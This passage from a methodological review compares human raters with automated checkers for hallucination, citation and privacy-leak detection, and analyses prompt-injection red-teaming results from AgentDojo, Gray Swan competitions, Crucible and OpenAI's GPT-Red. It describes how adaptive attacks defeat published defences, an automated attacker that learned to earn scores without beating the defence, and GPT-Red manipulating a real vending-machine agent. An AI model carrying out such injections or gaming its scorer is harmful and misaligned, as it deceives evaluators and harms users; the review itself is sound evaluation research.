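| It opened in 1974 | Contradicted | Contradicted | Supported | Contradicted |
| It was the first to lend computers | Unverifiable | Supported | Unverifiable | Unverifiable |
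| Doyle (1998) exists | Supported | Supported | Supported | Unverifiable |

The crowd rater looked up the date but took the citation as proof of the claim before it. The expert, a local historian, misremembered the date. The checker could not find Doyle's book.

The study still needs a rule for combining the labels. If one claim without support fails the answer, all three raters fail it and appear to agree perfectly, although they gave the same label to only one claim in four. If only contradicted claims count, the expert passes the answer. A study could instead report the share of claims that are supported. The true share is 50%, but either person's labels give 75% and the checker's give 25%.

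Failing an answer for a single bad claim also penalises long answers. If a checker wrongly flags 5% of sound claims, and its errors are independent, it would fail 5% of flawless answers that make one claim and $1-0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$ of those that make 20.

Raters also need a rule for hedged answers. *HalluScore* (Alansari and Luqman, 2026) counts a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model states it as fact. A hedged wrong answer counts as an ordinary error. This distinction is reasonable, but it means a model could lower its hallucination rate by hedging more, without getting any more questions right.

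### Laypeople, medical experts and GPT-4

Agarwal, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *MEDHALU*, gave the same health answers to three kinds of rater. The questions came from three existing collections, and about three-quarters of the answers were wrong ones that GPT-3.5 had been asked to write. The researchers hired 60 people through Prolific, 30 with at least an undergraduate degree in health or medicine and 30 without one. Each person had two hours to label 50 answers, or 2.4 minutes per answer. The third rater, GPT-4, labelled answers without consulting outside sources.

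The paper's main measure is macro-F1. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, and macro-F1 averages the F1 for spotting hallucinated answers with the F1 for recognising sound ones. A perfect rater scores 1. A rater who flagged every answer in HealthQA, the largest collection, would be right 75% of the time but score only 0.43.

| Rater | HealthQA | LiveQA | MedicationQA |
|---|---|---|---|
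| Laypeople | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| Medical experts | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4 with experts' reasoning | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.62 |

The experts did best in all three collections, while GPT-4 beat the laypeople only on LiveQA, which contains questions that members of the public sent to the US National Library of Medicine. For the last row, the researchers asked experts how they had reached their verdicts and gave GPT-4 that reasoning along with the answer. Its scores rose by five to seven points, a modest gain given that an expert's reasoning often reveals the verdict.

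Macro-F1 conceals what happened to false alarms. The paper also reports accuracy and macro recall, which is the average of sensitivity and specificity. If $\pi$ is the share of answers that are hallucinated, then

$$\text{accuracy} = \pi\,Se + (1-\pi)\,Sp \qquad \text{macro recall} = \frac{Se + Sp}{2}$$

With $\pi$ at about 0.75 for HealthQA, solving the two equations gives rough values for each rater:

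| Rater (HealthQA) | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | 59% | 91% |
| Medical experts | 78% | 90% |
| GPT-4 | 47% | 87% |
| GPT-4 with experts' reasoning | 99% | 27% |

Laypeople and experts raised false alarms about equally often, but experts missed fewer hallucinations. When given the experts' reasoning, GPT-4 caught almost every hallucination but wrongly flagged nearly three-quarters of the sound answers, up from about one in eight. On MedicationQA the same help seems to have worked better, raising sensitivity from about 45% to 59% without increasing false alarms.

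Agarwal and colleagues report a kappa of 0.83 between the experts and the intended labels, which can't be right as described. The experts' accuracy was 81% at best, and a yes-or-no label with that accuracy can't give a kappa much above 0.63. The study is decent evidence that medical training helped people in 2024, but it is old and provides almost no evidence about what current models can do, especially with a search engine.

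### Crowds against checkers that search

In *Long-form factuality in large language models*, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested SAFE, a program that uses an LLM to split a long answer into individual facts and look each one up on Google. They reported that SAFE agreed with existing crowd labels on 72% of facts and cost less than a twentieth as much as crowd labelling. In a sample of 100 disagreements, SAFE was right 76 times.

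The researchers themselves decided whether SAFE or the crowd was right in those 100 cases, using the whole web. The crowd workers had checked the facts against Wikipedia, so SAFE had more evidence than they did. If the sample was typical, the crowd was right in at most 24% of disagreements, which puts SAFE's accuracy at least $0.28 \times (76 - 24) \approx 15$ percentage points above the crowd's. Nobody rechecked the facts on which the two agreed, so the sample can't show how accurate either was overall.

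In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) used 1,918 sentences from real Gemini responses, each with a reference label. They had 475 crowd raters from Prolific label the sentences as accurate or not, with about five or six labels per sentence. Their automated checker splits a sentence into claims, searches for evidence, quotes it, and gives a verdict. It does this 50 times, takes the most common verdict, and uses the share of runs that agree with that verdict as its confidence.

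| Who labelled the sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One crowd rater, on average | 75.1% |
| Crowd's majority vote | 80.6% |
| Automated checker | 87.7% |
| Checker, with the crowd labelling the 280 sentences it was least sure of | 89.3% |
| The same, with the crowd shown the checker's evidence | 91.3% |

The checker was more accurate than the crowd overall, but less accurate on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower (60.5% compared with 71.3%). Using the crowd's labels for those sentences therefore added about 30 correct labels. At the crowd's average speed of 25 labels an hour, this labelling took around 60 hours of paid work, or two hours per additional correct label. Having the crowd label all 1,918 sentences would have taken about 420 hours and produced less accurate labels than the checker alone.

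The researchers chose the 62% cut-off because it gave some of the best results on these same sentences, so the 1.6-point gain is probably slightly overstated. The reference labels also came from people, whom the paper describes as "high quality human raters". Even so, the study provides better evidence than SAFE for using a checker first and people second, because it measures accuracy on all the sentences and shows where people help.

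### Real papers labelled as fake

Invented citations seem ideal for automated checking, since a work either exists or doesn't. An audit of the papers that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, accepted in 2025 found fabricated citations in 53 of them. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested checkers on bibliography entries, some correct and others fake or wrong in some detail. The table gives results for six of the checkers. Its last column is calculated with the precision formula for a more realistic case, in which 2% of citations are bad.

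| Checker | Sensitivity | Sound entries wrongly flagged | Precision at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 5% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 16% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 | 84% | 41% | 4% |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 97% | 48% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91% | 70% | 3% |
| Rule-based tool, then Sonnet 4.6 with searches | 99% | 4% | 35% |

Searching made GPT-5.1 more sensitive but did not reduce its false alarms. The model tended to flag an entry as soon as one database had no match, and every database lacks some real papers. The combination in the last row avoids this by sending the LLM only the entries that the rule-based tool can't settle. But the researchers developed that tool alongside the benchmark, so its results are a best case. On a sample of 150 entries, a shorter prompt cut GPT-5.1's false-alarm rate from 58% to 21%, but it also lowered sensitivity from 91% to 72%.

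Kim and colleagues also used three LLMs as raters on 132 entries. Eighty were bad citations from real incidents, and the other 52 were real papers that the researchers had labelled as fake until an audit led them to correct the labels. The LLMs' majority vote was right on 97.5% of the bad citations but only 32.7% of the real papers. It would have repeated most of the original labelling errors, yet a test on only the bad citations would have made it look almost perfect. The 52 papers were unusually difficult, and "uncertain" counted as flagging a citation, so the 32.7% isn't typical of these models. No people labelled the 132 entries, so the experiment can't show whether a crowd would have done better.

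*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (November 2026) reports that an automated lookup matched blind human labels on only 46% of a hand-checked sample. The lookup couldn't distinguish works that don't exist from works missing from its databases, or tell whether a real work supports the claim citing it. The researchers therefore had an LLM with web search review the 31,980 citations that the lookup had not confirmed as real. They initially accepted the confirmed citations without review, which had worked on earlier data but failed on the new data, so they had to amend the procedure.

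Studies also differ in what they count as a fake citation. If a reference names a real paper but the wrong conference, *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* counts it as real, while *CiteAudit* (2026), another citation benchmark, counts it as a hallucination. This choice can change which checker performs best. In the benchmark by Kim and colleagues, four of the 14 error types involve inaccurate details about real works. When the researchers counted flags on those four as false alarms, the rule-based tool on its own overtook the combination of the tool and an LLM.

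In *CiteAudit*, at least two authors reviewed each citation, discussed any disagreement, and dropped the citations they could not agree on. This makes the remaining labels more trustworthy but probably makes the benchmark easier, since citations that careful reviewers cannot agree on are likely to be hard for a checker too.

### How much depends on evidence and time

People appear far more reliable when they are given the right answer. For *HalluScore*, two annotators labelled the responses of 17 models to 827 Arabic questions, comparing each response with a verified answer and supporting evidence. Their agreement (kappa) was between 0.94 and 0.98 for every model. Most of the responses were short, so the task was close to checking whether two answers matched.

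Alansari and colleagues then ran a competition to detect these hallucinations automatically. The best systems had an AUROC of about 0.77, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Comparing these systems with the human annotators would be unfair, because the annotators had verified answers, while the rules limited the systems to small models and banned them from searching. The questions were also harder than most, because the researchers had dropped early candidates on which two or fewer of the 17 models hallucinated.

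In a second part of the competition, systems had to detect hallucinations and then pick the correct answer from six options. In one version they received the options only after judging the response, and in the other they received them beforehand. Receiving them first raised the average combined score by about four points on Islamic knowledge and ten points on general knowledge, even though five of the six options were wrong.

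In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked specialists with PhD-level knowledge to check claims from long research reports written by AI. Working unassisted, the specialists correctly judged only 60.8% of a hidden set of claims with known answers. The researchers then let automated checkers challenge the specialists' labels if they submitted evidence, and a specialist decided each dispute. After four rounds, accuracy on the hidden claims was 90.9%. The improvement could have come from the evidence, the extra time, or the easier task of choosing between two positions.

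Extra time may also partly explain why raters became more accurate when Jain and colleagues repeated their experiment with the same pool. The accuracy of individual raters working without help rose from 75.1% in the first wave to 82.7% in the third, which the researchers attribute to practice. But raters had also slowed down, from 25 labels per paid hour to an average of 13 across the groups in the third wave, some of which had extra material to read. Raters in the first wave spent about two and a half minutes per sentence, which made them as rushed as the medical experts in *MEDHALU*.

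These results suggest that evidence and time matter more than whether the rater is a person or a program, but this is still a hypothesis, and one result counts against it. On the 280 sentences that were hardest for the checker, individual crowd raters in the second wave were right 69.3% of the time without help, almost nine points more than the checker. Seeing the checker's search results and evidence raised their accuracy by four points, to 73.3%. The comparison with the raters is unfair to the checker, though, because the researchers picked those sentences for the checker's low confidence.

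Kim and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 the findings of their rule-based tool for every citation. The model's false alarms fell from 41% to 14%, but it often rejected the tool's findings when they were correct. The tool alone caught 98.5% of citations with swapped author lists, while GPT-5.1, given the tool's findings, caught only 48%.

A direct test would have crowd raters, experts and an LLM judge the same claims with and without an identical packet of sources. Some of the human raters would get two minutes per claim and others ten. If the hypothesis is right, giving any type of rater the packet or extra time should improve accuracy more than switching to another type of rater. Some packets should omit the decisive source, to show which raters treat missing evidence as proof of fabrication.

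### Showing raters what a model found

A model can also help people check facts by finding evidence or pointing out possible errors. Jain and colleagues compared nine versions of this help, each with its own group of raters. Only one version significantly improved accuracy on the 280 hard sentences. It showed raters the model's search results and quoted evidence, but not its reasoning or verdict.

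Versions of the assistance that included the checker's verdict helped raters more when the verdict was right and hurt their accuracy more when it was wrong. On sentences the checker had judged correctly, raters were right 71% of the time without help, 79% with evidence, and 86% with the reasoning and verdict as well. When the checker was wrong, raters who saw its reasoning and verdict did significantly worse than those who saw nothing, while raters who saw only the evidence did about as well as they did without help. In a debate-style version, raters saw one argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it was not, which had little effect on their accuracy.

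By the third wave, the evidence no longer measurably helped the more practised raters, and seeing the full output with its verdict and confidence made them significantly less accurate. Practice may also account for some of the 91.3% in the earlier table, because that experiment took place later than the one without evidence. In the third wave, the checker and unaided raters together reached 90.3%. A company that pays for this kind of help should therefore keep an unaided group for comparison.

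Experiments with code have had mixed results too. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese and colleagues (2024) tested CriticGPT, a model trained to critique computer programs. According to Jain and colleagues' summary, CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. Critiques that covered more of the real problems also tended to include more invented ones.

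A study of raters assisted by a critic should report false alarms separately from accuracy, because the critic can invent problems. Suppose a rater working alone wrongly flags 10% of sound claims. A critic then raises a plausible but mistaken objection to 20% of sound claims, and the rater accepts half of those objections. On the other 80%, the rater behaves as before. The false-alarm rate rises to $0.8 \times 10\% + 0.2 \times 50\% = 18\%$. If most claims are sound, the extra false alarms could outweigh a large gain in sensitivity.

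The same caution applies when people check an LLM judge by reading its explanations. In *Target-Aware Curation of Hallucination Stress Tests for Large Language Models*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a small judge, LLaMA-3.1-8B, to score how badly responses hallucinated, from 0 to 100. An editing program repeatedly rewrote each prompt to provoke a worse response, and the researchers kept the response with the highest score. Mechanical Turk workers then read 40 of the judge's explanations and approved 90% of those for reasoning errors and 95% for unsupported additions.

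The judge did less well in a claim-by-claim check. With help from a model, the researchers split the 1,000 saved responses into 3,821 claims and found that the source did not support 1,352 of them. The unsupported claims came from 577 responses, but the judge had given 756 responses a score of 80 or more, so at least 179 of its high scores went to responses in which the check found no unsupported claim. Some of these responses may contain faulty reasoning, which half of the runs were meant to provoke and which this kind of check can miss, but the judge was probably wrong to flag others.

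The researchers also had an expert in language processing score 50 responses independently, and half of the expert's scores were within four points of the judge's. This is stronger evidence than the workers' approval, because the expert was not just reacting to the judge's explanation. But the judge scored 41 of the 50 responses at 80 or more, so the check provides little evidence about hallucinations that the judge scored low.

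## Detecting prompt injection

People who check for hallucination have to find evidence, but whether a prompt injection worked is usually clear from the system's own records, so crowd raters have little to add as labellers. Finding an attack that works is harder, and people have contributed mostly by doing this as red-teamers. Programs now do it too, so the comparison is between people who write attacks, programs that search for them, and fixed sets of old attacks.

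### How AgentDojo scores an attack

AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark from 2024, simulates services such as an office workspace, Slack and a travel site. Each scenario pairs a user task with an injection task. For example, the user might ask who is attending a meeting, while the attacker wants the agent to email a stranger. The benchmark puts the attacker's text in something the agent will read, such as the meeting's calendar entry. After the agent finishes, a program checks what it did.

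Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, used AgentDojo for a competition with more than 500 participants. An attack scored points only if it achieved the injection task and left the agent able to finish the user's task. In their main results, the researchers counted any attack that achieved the injection task, because they had used that standard for their automated attacks. Researchers need to state which rule they used, since an attack may cause harm even if it prevents the agent from finishing the user's task.

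The automatic check sometimes failed, so human judges ruled on appeals. But appeals correct only missed successes, because competitors have no reason to complain when a failed attack passes. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 attempts succeed, and that the scorer counts 190 of them but also 1% of the 9,800 failures, for a total of 288. If competitors appeal all ten missed successes and win, the total rises to 298, which is even further from the true 200. Human adjudicators should therefore also check a random sample of the credited successes. Nasr and colleagues checked all their attacks by hand to make sure that none merely exploited the scoring, a sensible precaution because one of their automated attackers had learned to earn high scores without defeating the defence.

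Some criteria can't be checked from the system's state. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which most attacks had to make the agent do something harmful without the user noticing. A program checked for the harmful action. An LLM judge then scored the agent's final reply from 0 to 10 on concealment and sometimes on other criteria. Of the 41 scenarios, 32 used both checks, seven used only the program and two used only the LLM judge.

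The second check nearly halved the attack success rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about 53% of those also satisfied the LLM judge, which gives the 8.5% that the paper reports. The researchers based the judge's pass mark on experience from earlier competitions and did not tune it on the new data. LLM judges can also do badly on the unusual outputs that attacks produce, as they did in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. Crowd raters could help here, because ordinary users who see only the final reply are well placed to say whether they would have noticed anything wrong.

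Companies that buy automated red-teaming have the same problem. *GreyZone* (2026), a study of threats to agents, points out that nobody can evaluate such a service without stating what counts as success and what evidence would show it.

### Fixed attacks, automated search and human competitors

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks. Most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, which typically used a fixed set of old attacks or a weak automated attacker. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time.

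The attacks on AgentDojo came from a search program that repeatedly revises an attack based on the agent's responses, for up to 800 queries. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded against two models, with no defence and with three of the defences. Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, PIGuard is a classifier that blocks suspicious text, and MELON runs the agent twice and compares its actions. The last column shows how many ordinary tasks the agent completed when not under attack.

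| Defence | Model | Fixed attack | Search program | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| None | GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| Spotlighting | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 47% | 76% |
| PIGuard | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| PIGuard | GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 49% | 54% |
| MELON | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 89% | 58% |
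| MELON | GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 71% | 66% |

GPT-5 Mini resisted the fixed attack every time even without a defence, so the fixed test could not show whether any defence helped it, but the search program could.

The last column reflects the effect of false alarms. With PIGuard, Gemini completed 39% of ordinary tasks, down from 74%, presumably because the classifier often mistook harmless text for an attack. A study that reported only the attack success rate would make PIGuard look like the best of the three defences for Gemini, even though it also stops the agent from completing many ordinary tasks. Nasr and colleagues doubt that such filters would keep even their modest protection if developers tuned them to an acceptable false-alarm rate.

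The search program and the human competitors had 29 scenarios in common:

| Attacker | Scenarios beaten |
|---|---|
| Fixed attack | 0% |
| Search program, up to 800 queries | 69% |
| Best individual who attempted all 29 | 75% |
| All competitors together | 100% |

The 100% is less impressive than it looks, because a scenario counted as beaten if any competitor succeeded. If each of 100 competitors had only a 5% chance of beating a scenario, the chance that at least one would succeed is $1-0.95^{100} \approx 99\%$. The search program ran only once on each scenario, and the researchers expect it would have done considerably better with several independent runs.

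Comparing the program with individuals is fairer, and the difference is small. The program beat 20 of the 29 scenarios, and the best person beat about 22. Only three people attempted all 29, and the program did better than two of them. People also put more effort into some scenarios than others. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that a skilled person outperforms a program. It is better evidence that a large and varied group finds attacks that one run of a program misses, since the competitors beat the nine scenarios that the program didn't. The competition offered \$20,000 in prizes for 40 challenges, or \$500 per challenge, not counting the cost of running it.

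### Two public competitions

Gray Swan AI, a security company, has run two larger competitions with government institutes and AI developers. The first, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (July 2025), included both direct and indirect injections. The second, described by Dziemian and colleagues, included only indirect ones.

| | Published July 2025 | Published March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
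| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models attacked | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per attempt | 3.4% | 3.2% |
| Prize money | \$171,800 | \$40,000 |

The success rates in the two competitions are almost the same, but agents may still have been safer in the second. Its models and scenarios were different, and it usually required concealment, which makes success harder.

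In the second competition, success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attackers could see the conversation in advance and knew exactly which action they had to provoke, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. An attacker who can adapt over several turns might do better. The models date from 2025 and mostly ran with reasoning switched off, so the rates are weak evidence about the agents on sale in late 2026.

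Both papers' data give much higher attack success rates with a different denominator. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports one such rate, 12.7%, by dividing successes by user sessions, each of which can contain many attempts. By that measure, 27.1% of indirect injections and 5.7% of direct ones succeeded. In the second competition, participants could try an attack and see how the agent responded before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging. They submitted 67,634 attempts. Dividing by submissions would have raised the rate from 3.2% to 12.8%, because people mostly submit attacks that already look promising.

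### From 2% to 100% on the same data

The choice of denominator matters even more in data from Crucible, a public site where people practise attacking AI systems. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges. Many of the challenges required the user to get an LLM to reveal a secret string, so the site could verify success automatically. The table gives four success rates, the last two calculated from the paper's other figures.

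| What counts as one try | Success rate |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 1.97% |
| One user working on one challenge | 48.79% |
| One user, across all challenges tried | 58.9% |
| One challenge, across all users | 100% |

All four are correct. A user who fails 49 times and then solves a challenge has a success rate of 2% by the first measure and 100% by the second.

A few persistent users or hard challenges can dominate the rate per attempt. One user made 37,698 attempts, about 18% of the total. One very hard challenge received 55,201 attempts, of which 0.03% succeeded, and leaving it out would raise the overall rate from 1.97% to about 2.6%. The rate per user and challenge avoids this problem but does not show how many attempts were made, which averaged 32. The rate per attempt matters most to a company that can detect and block an attacker after a few failures. If attackers can try as often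 as they like, it matters more whether anyone ever succeeds.

### Did automation help?

Mulla and colleagues also compared manual and automated red-teaming. Counting each user's work on each challenge as one case, they found that users succeeded in 69.5% of cases where they used automation and 47.6% of those where they didn't. "Automated" on Crucible means that a person wrote or ran a program to help, so people were involved in both kinds of case. The result therefore need not contradict the competition results of Nasr and colleagues, in which people collectively beat the search program.

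Users also chose their own methods, and those who automated may have differed in other ways, such as by picking easier challenges. A rough check using the paper's results for each challenge suggests that the mix of challenges explains hardly any of the gap. If the automated cases had succeeded only as often as manual ones on the same challenges, about 48% of them would have succeeded, which is almost exactly the overall manual rate.

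Skill and persistence are harder to rule out. People who can write an attack program probably know more about LLMs than the average visitor, and they keep going for longer. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones 8.0. Persistence also affected how the researchers classified sessions, because their first rules labelled any session with more than 1,000 requests as automated and any with ten or fewer as manual. Someone who typed three prompts and lost interest therefore counts as a manual failure. Another bias favours manual sessions, because someone who solves a challenge by hand in two minutes has no reason to write a program and counts as a manual success. This probably helps explain why manual solves took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 for automated ones.

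How mixed methods are classified matters little. Of the 347 automated cases, 187 were hybrids, in which the user had also worked by hand. These counted as automated even if a hand-typed prompt solved the challenge. Users succeeded in 63.1% of the hybrid cases and 76.9% of the purely automated ones. Moving every hybrid to the manual group would leave that group's success rate at about 48%, so the gap between the manual and automated groups would widen.

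The session labels are less reliable. After the first rules and a trained classifier, two LLMs judged the remaining candidates. The researchers report that they counted a session as automated if either LLM flagged it, and give a total of 868. That can't be right as described, because GPT-4o alone flagged 881. They also suspect that they labelled some manual sessions as automated. Automated sessions made up only 4% of the total, so if the process had wrongly flagged even 2% of manual sessions, those errors would account for more than two-fifths of the sessions labelled automated.

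Crucible is therefore good evidence that users who automated did better on the same challenges, but weak evidence that automation was the reason. A better study would recruit red-teamers of similar skill, randomly assign half to work by hand and half to automate, and give everyone the same number of hours.

### Incentives, repeated attempts and reused attacks

Prizes affect what people attack and how often. In the competition run by Nasr and colleagues, the shortest successful attack on each challenge won \$200, so people who had already succeeded had a reason to submit shorter versions. The first Gray Swan competition paid partly for the total number of successes, which rewards reusing a working attack wherever it is likely to succeed again. It also paid for being the first to beat a target, which rewards work on harder targets. Attacks on the same agent could have quite different success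 rates under the two kinds of prize.

When volunteers choose their own targets, defences can appear to make models more vulnerable. Nasr and colleagues' competition included versions of six models with and without PromptGuard, a filter against injections. For five of the six, attacks succeeded more often when the filter was on. The rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 9.3% of submissions to 23.8%. A filter that only blocks text is unlikely to have made the models easier to attack. More likely, the people attacking the two versions differed in skill or prior practice. To measure a defence's effect, researchers should assign attackers to the two versions at random or run the same attacks against both.

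Repeated attempts turn a low rate into a high risk, though by less than simple arithmetic suggests. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If attempts were independent, Claude Opus 4.5's rate of 0.5% would give attackers a 39% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts and over 99% in 1,000. Opus faced about 12,000 attempts in the second Gray Swan competition, or roughly 324 for each of the 37 scenarios in the final results. At that rate, attackers would be expected to beat about 30 scenarios, but they beat 13. Attempts are not independent, because some scenarios are much harder than others and people often try variations on an idea that has already failed. A safety report should therefore state both that 0.5% of attempts succeeded and that attackers beat 13 of 37 scenarios, because neither figure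 can be worked out from the other.

Reused attacks raise success rates because they have already worked once. Dziemian and colleagues took 2,679 successful attacks from the competition and ran them against every model.

| Model | Original attempts that succeeded | Reused attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | 45% |

How well reused attacks work also depends on which model they first beat. Those that had beaten Opus worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, while none of those that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus. A test set drawn mainly from attacks on weak models will therefore make a strong model look safer than it is. A model that joins a competition late can look less safe than it is, because participants already know what works. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* warns that this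 may have inflated the rate for OpenAI's o3.

Many successful attacks can also exploit the same weakness. Dziemian and colleagues removed exact duplicates but still found a group of 63 nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Counting them as 63 independent successes would make the margin of error too small.

A success may also be partly luck. The organisers of the second competition judged each attack only once, and when they repeated successful attacks on the same models, many failed. Running every attack several times would show which ones work reliably.

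Old attacks can make a useful automated benchmark. The first Gray Swan competition produced a set of 4,700 attacks, chosen with the help of a strict LLM judge. Models failed in 20% to 60% of scenarios when tested with one attack per scenario, and most failed in nearly all scenarios when tested with ten. Such a benchmark lets a developer reuse the work of human red-teamers at little cost, but it goes out of date as developers train models to resist the attacks. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that one type of attack could succeed 95% of the time or more on GPT-5.1 but succeeded less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol.

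### Stronger automated attackers

GPT-Red is an automated attacker that OpenAI trained against a range of defending models, using about as much computing power as some of its largest training runs of this kind. OpenAI tested it on a replica of the second Gray Swan competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers, reversing the October 2025 result, in which humans did better.

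Given the size of the gap, GPT-Red is probably the stronger attacker on this task, but the human figure may be too low. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the number of attempts or hours for either side. If the human figure comes from the original competition, it reflects limited effort, because GPT-5.1 joined late and received fewer attempts than any other model. The announcement also doesn't give the cost per success, so it can't show whether a company with a fixed budget should spend it on people or computing.

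Differences in instructions and access can also make such comparisons unequal. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) compared the instructions that earlier exercises gave to people and to automated agents. People tended to get long instructions about a specific field and to work through a chat window. Agents more often got general instructions about harm and a direct programming connection, which allows more complex attacks. If an agent finds more failures, the connection may be part of the reason. According to *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, the tests in Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* (October 2026) concerned jailbreaks of biosafety safeguards, so their results don't apply to prompt injection.

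GPT-Red also performed well outside a simulation. OpenAI let it practise on a copy of an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office and then attack the real one. GPT-Red achieved all three of its goals, including cutting the price of an expensive item to \$0.50 and cancelling another customer's order.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 Sol, which now fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. That figure is a poor guide to how the model would do against other attackers, because the model trained on GPT-Red's attacks. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that about 3.8% of a set of "stronger" injections still succeed. People who have never seen GPT-Red's attacks, or an automated attacker built by another company, would provide a more independent test, though the people might find fewer weaknesses per hour.

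## Detecting privacy leakage

Some prompt injections are meant to steal private information, but an agent can also leak it without an attacker, by telling someone more than they should know. The way to detect a leak depends on who can see it.

| Who can see the information | Example | How to find the leak |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone who uses the model | The model recites a phone number from its training data | Statistical test |
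| The wrong user | A customer sees a password from the system's instructions | Search for the password |
| The wrong recipient of a message | An agent sends a colleague's medical history to a client | Judge what the client may know |
| Only the agent and its operator | An agent opens payroll files it doesn't need | Check the log of opened files |

Exact matching finds a known secret unless the model alters it, for example by translating a password or spelling it out letter by letter. Human raters can catch these altered versions but add little else.

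Detecting memorised training data requires a statistical test because a model can sometimes correctly complete a record that was not in its training data. Suppose a tester prompts a model with the openings of 200 records from its training data and 200 similar records that were not in it. The model correctly completes 30 of the first group (15%) and 4 of the second (2%). This gap is far too large to be due to chance, so the model has memorised some records. But a person reading the 30 completions could not tell which ones were lucky guesses.

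Detecting privacy leakage requires judgement when one recipient is allowed to know a fact and another is not. Crowds could be most useful in these cases, which are also where people and automated judges disagree most.

### One customer, two recipients

Contextual integrity describes a flow of information by its sender, recipient, subject (the person the information is about), type, and the condition under which it is shared. Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested agents on a task in which all five matter. The agent reads about new customers in a company's internal channel. If a customer is a VIP, the agent asks one outside partner to register them and another to make the first delivery. The sender is always the company and the subject the customer, but the two partners are allowed to know different things about the customer.

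| Type of information | Registration partner | Delivery partner |
|---|---|---|
| Name and address | Must not receive | Must receive |
| Contract plan and payment status | Must receive | Must not receive |
| Phone number | Must not receive | Must receive, partly masked |
| Internal notes | Must not receive | Must not receive |

The delivery partner may receive the phone number only if it is masked.

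A program with a table of what each recipient may know could check each message against it without a human rater. Most companies have no such table for most of the information their agents handle, so someone has to decide who may know what, either beforehand or while labelling the outputs.

### The international joint exercise

The largest comparison of people and LLM judges on leakage by agents comes from a network of government AI safety institutes and similar bodies. In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report on work by Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. One part, led by Singapore, tested agents for fraud and leakage of sensitive information. The institutes translated 156 English tasks, mostly adapted from public benchmarks, into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili,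 Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Two agents attempted every task once in each of the nine languages, for 2,808 runs. Their tools were simulated, so no real money or data moved.

Some tasks came from a malicious user, who might ask for someone else's chat history. In others, the request was harmless but a file contained an injected instruction. A third group, used only to test for leakage, had no attacker but contained a trap, such as a request to post tweets from a file when one of them included a password. Agents passed by refusing the malicious requests, ignoring the injected instructions, and completing the harmless tasks safely or asking for clarification.

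Human annotators and two LLM judges labelled each run pass or fail. The annotators could also answer "NA" if, for instance, a technical fault made the run impossible to assess. The discrepancy rate is the share of runs, excluding NAs, on which a judge and the annotators gave different labels.

| | Role | Lowest language | Highest language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (large, closed) | Agent: pass rate | 33% | 57% |
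| Model B (smaller, open) | Agent: pass rate | 14% | 35% |
| Model C (large, closed) | Judge: discrepancy rate | 15% | 36% |
| Model D (smaller, open) | Judge: discrepancy rate | 23% | 41% |

Discrepancies were generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Model D's developer says the model supports only English, so its results in the other eight languages are a poor guide to how well a suitable judge could perform.

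These headline rates combine fraud with leakage. Some of the institutes' appendices on individual languages separate them:

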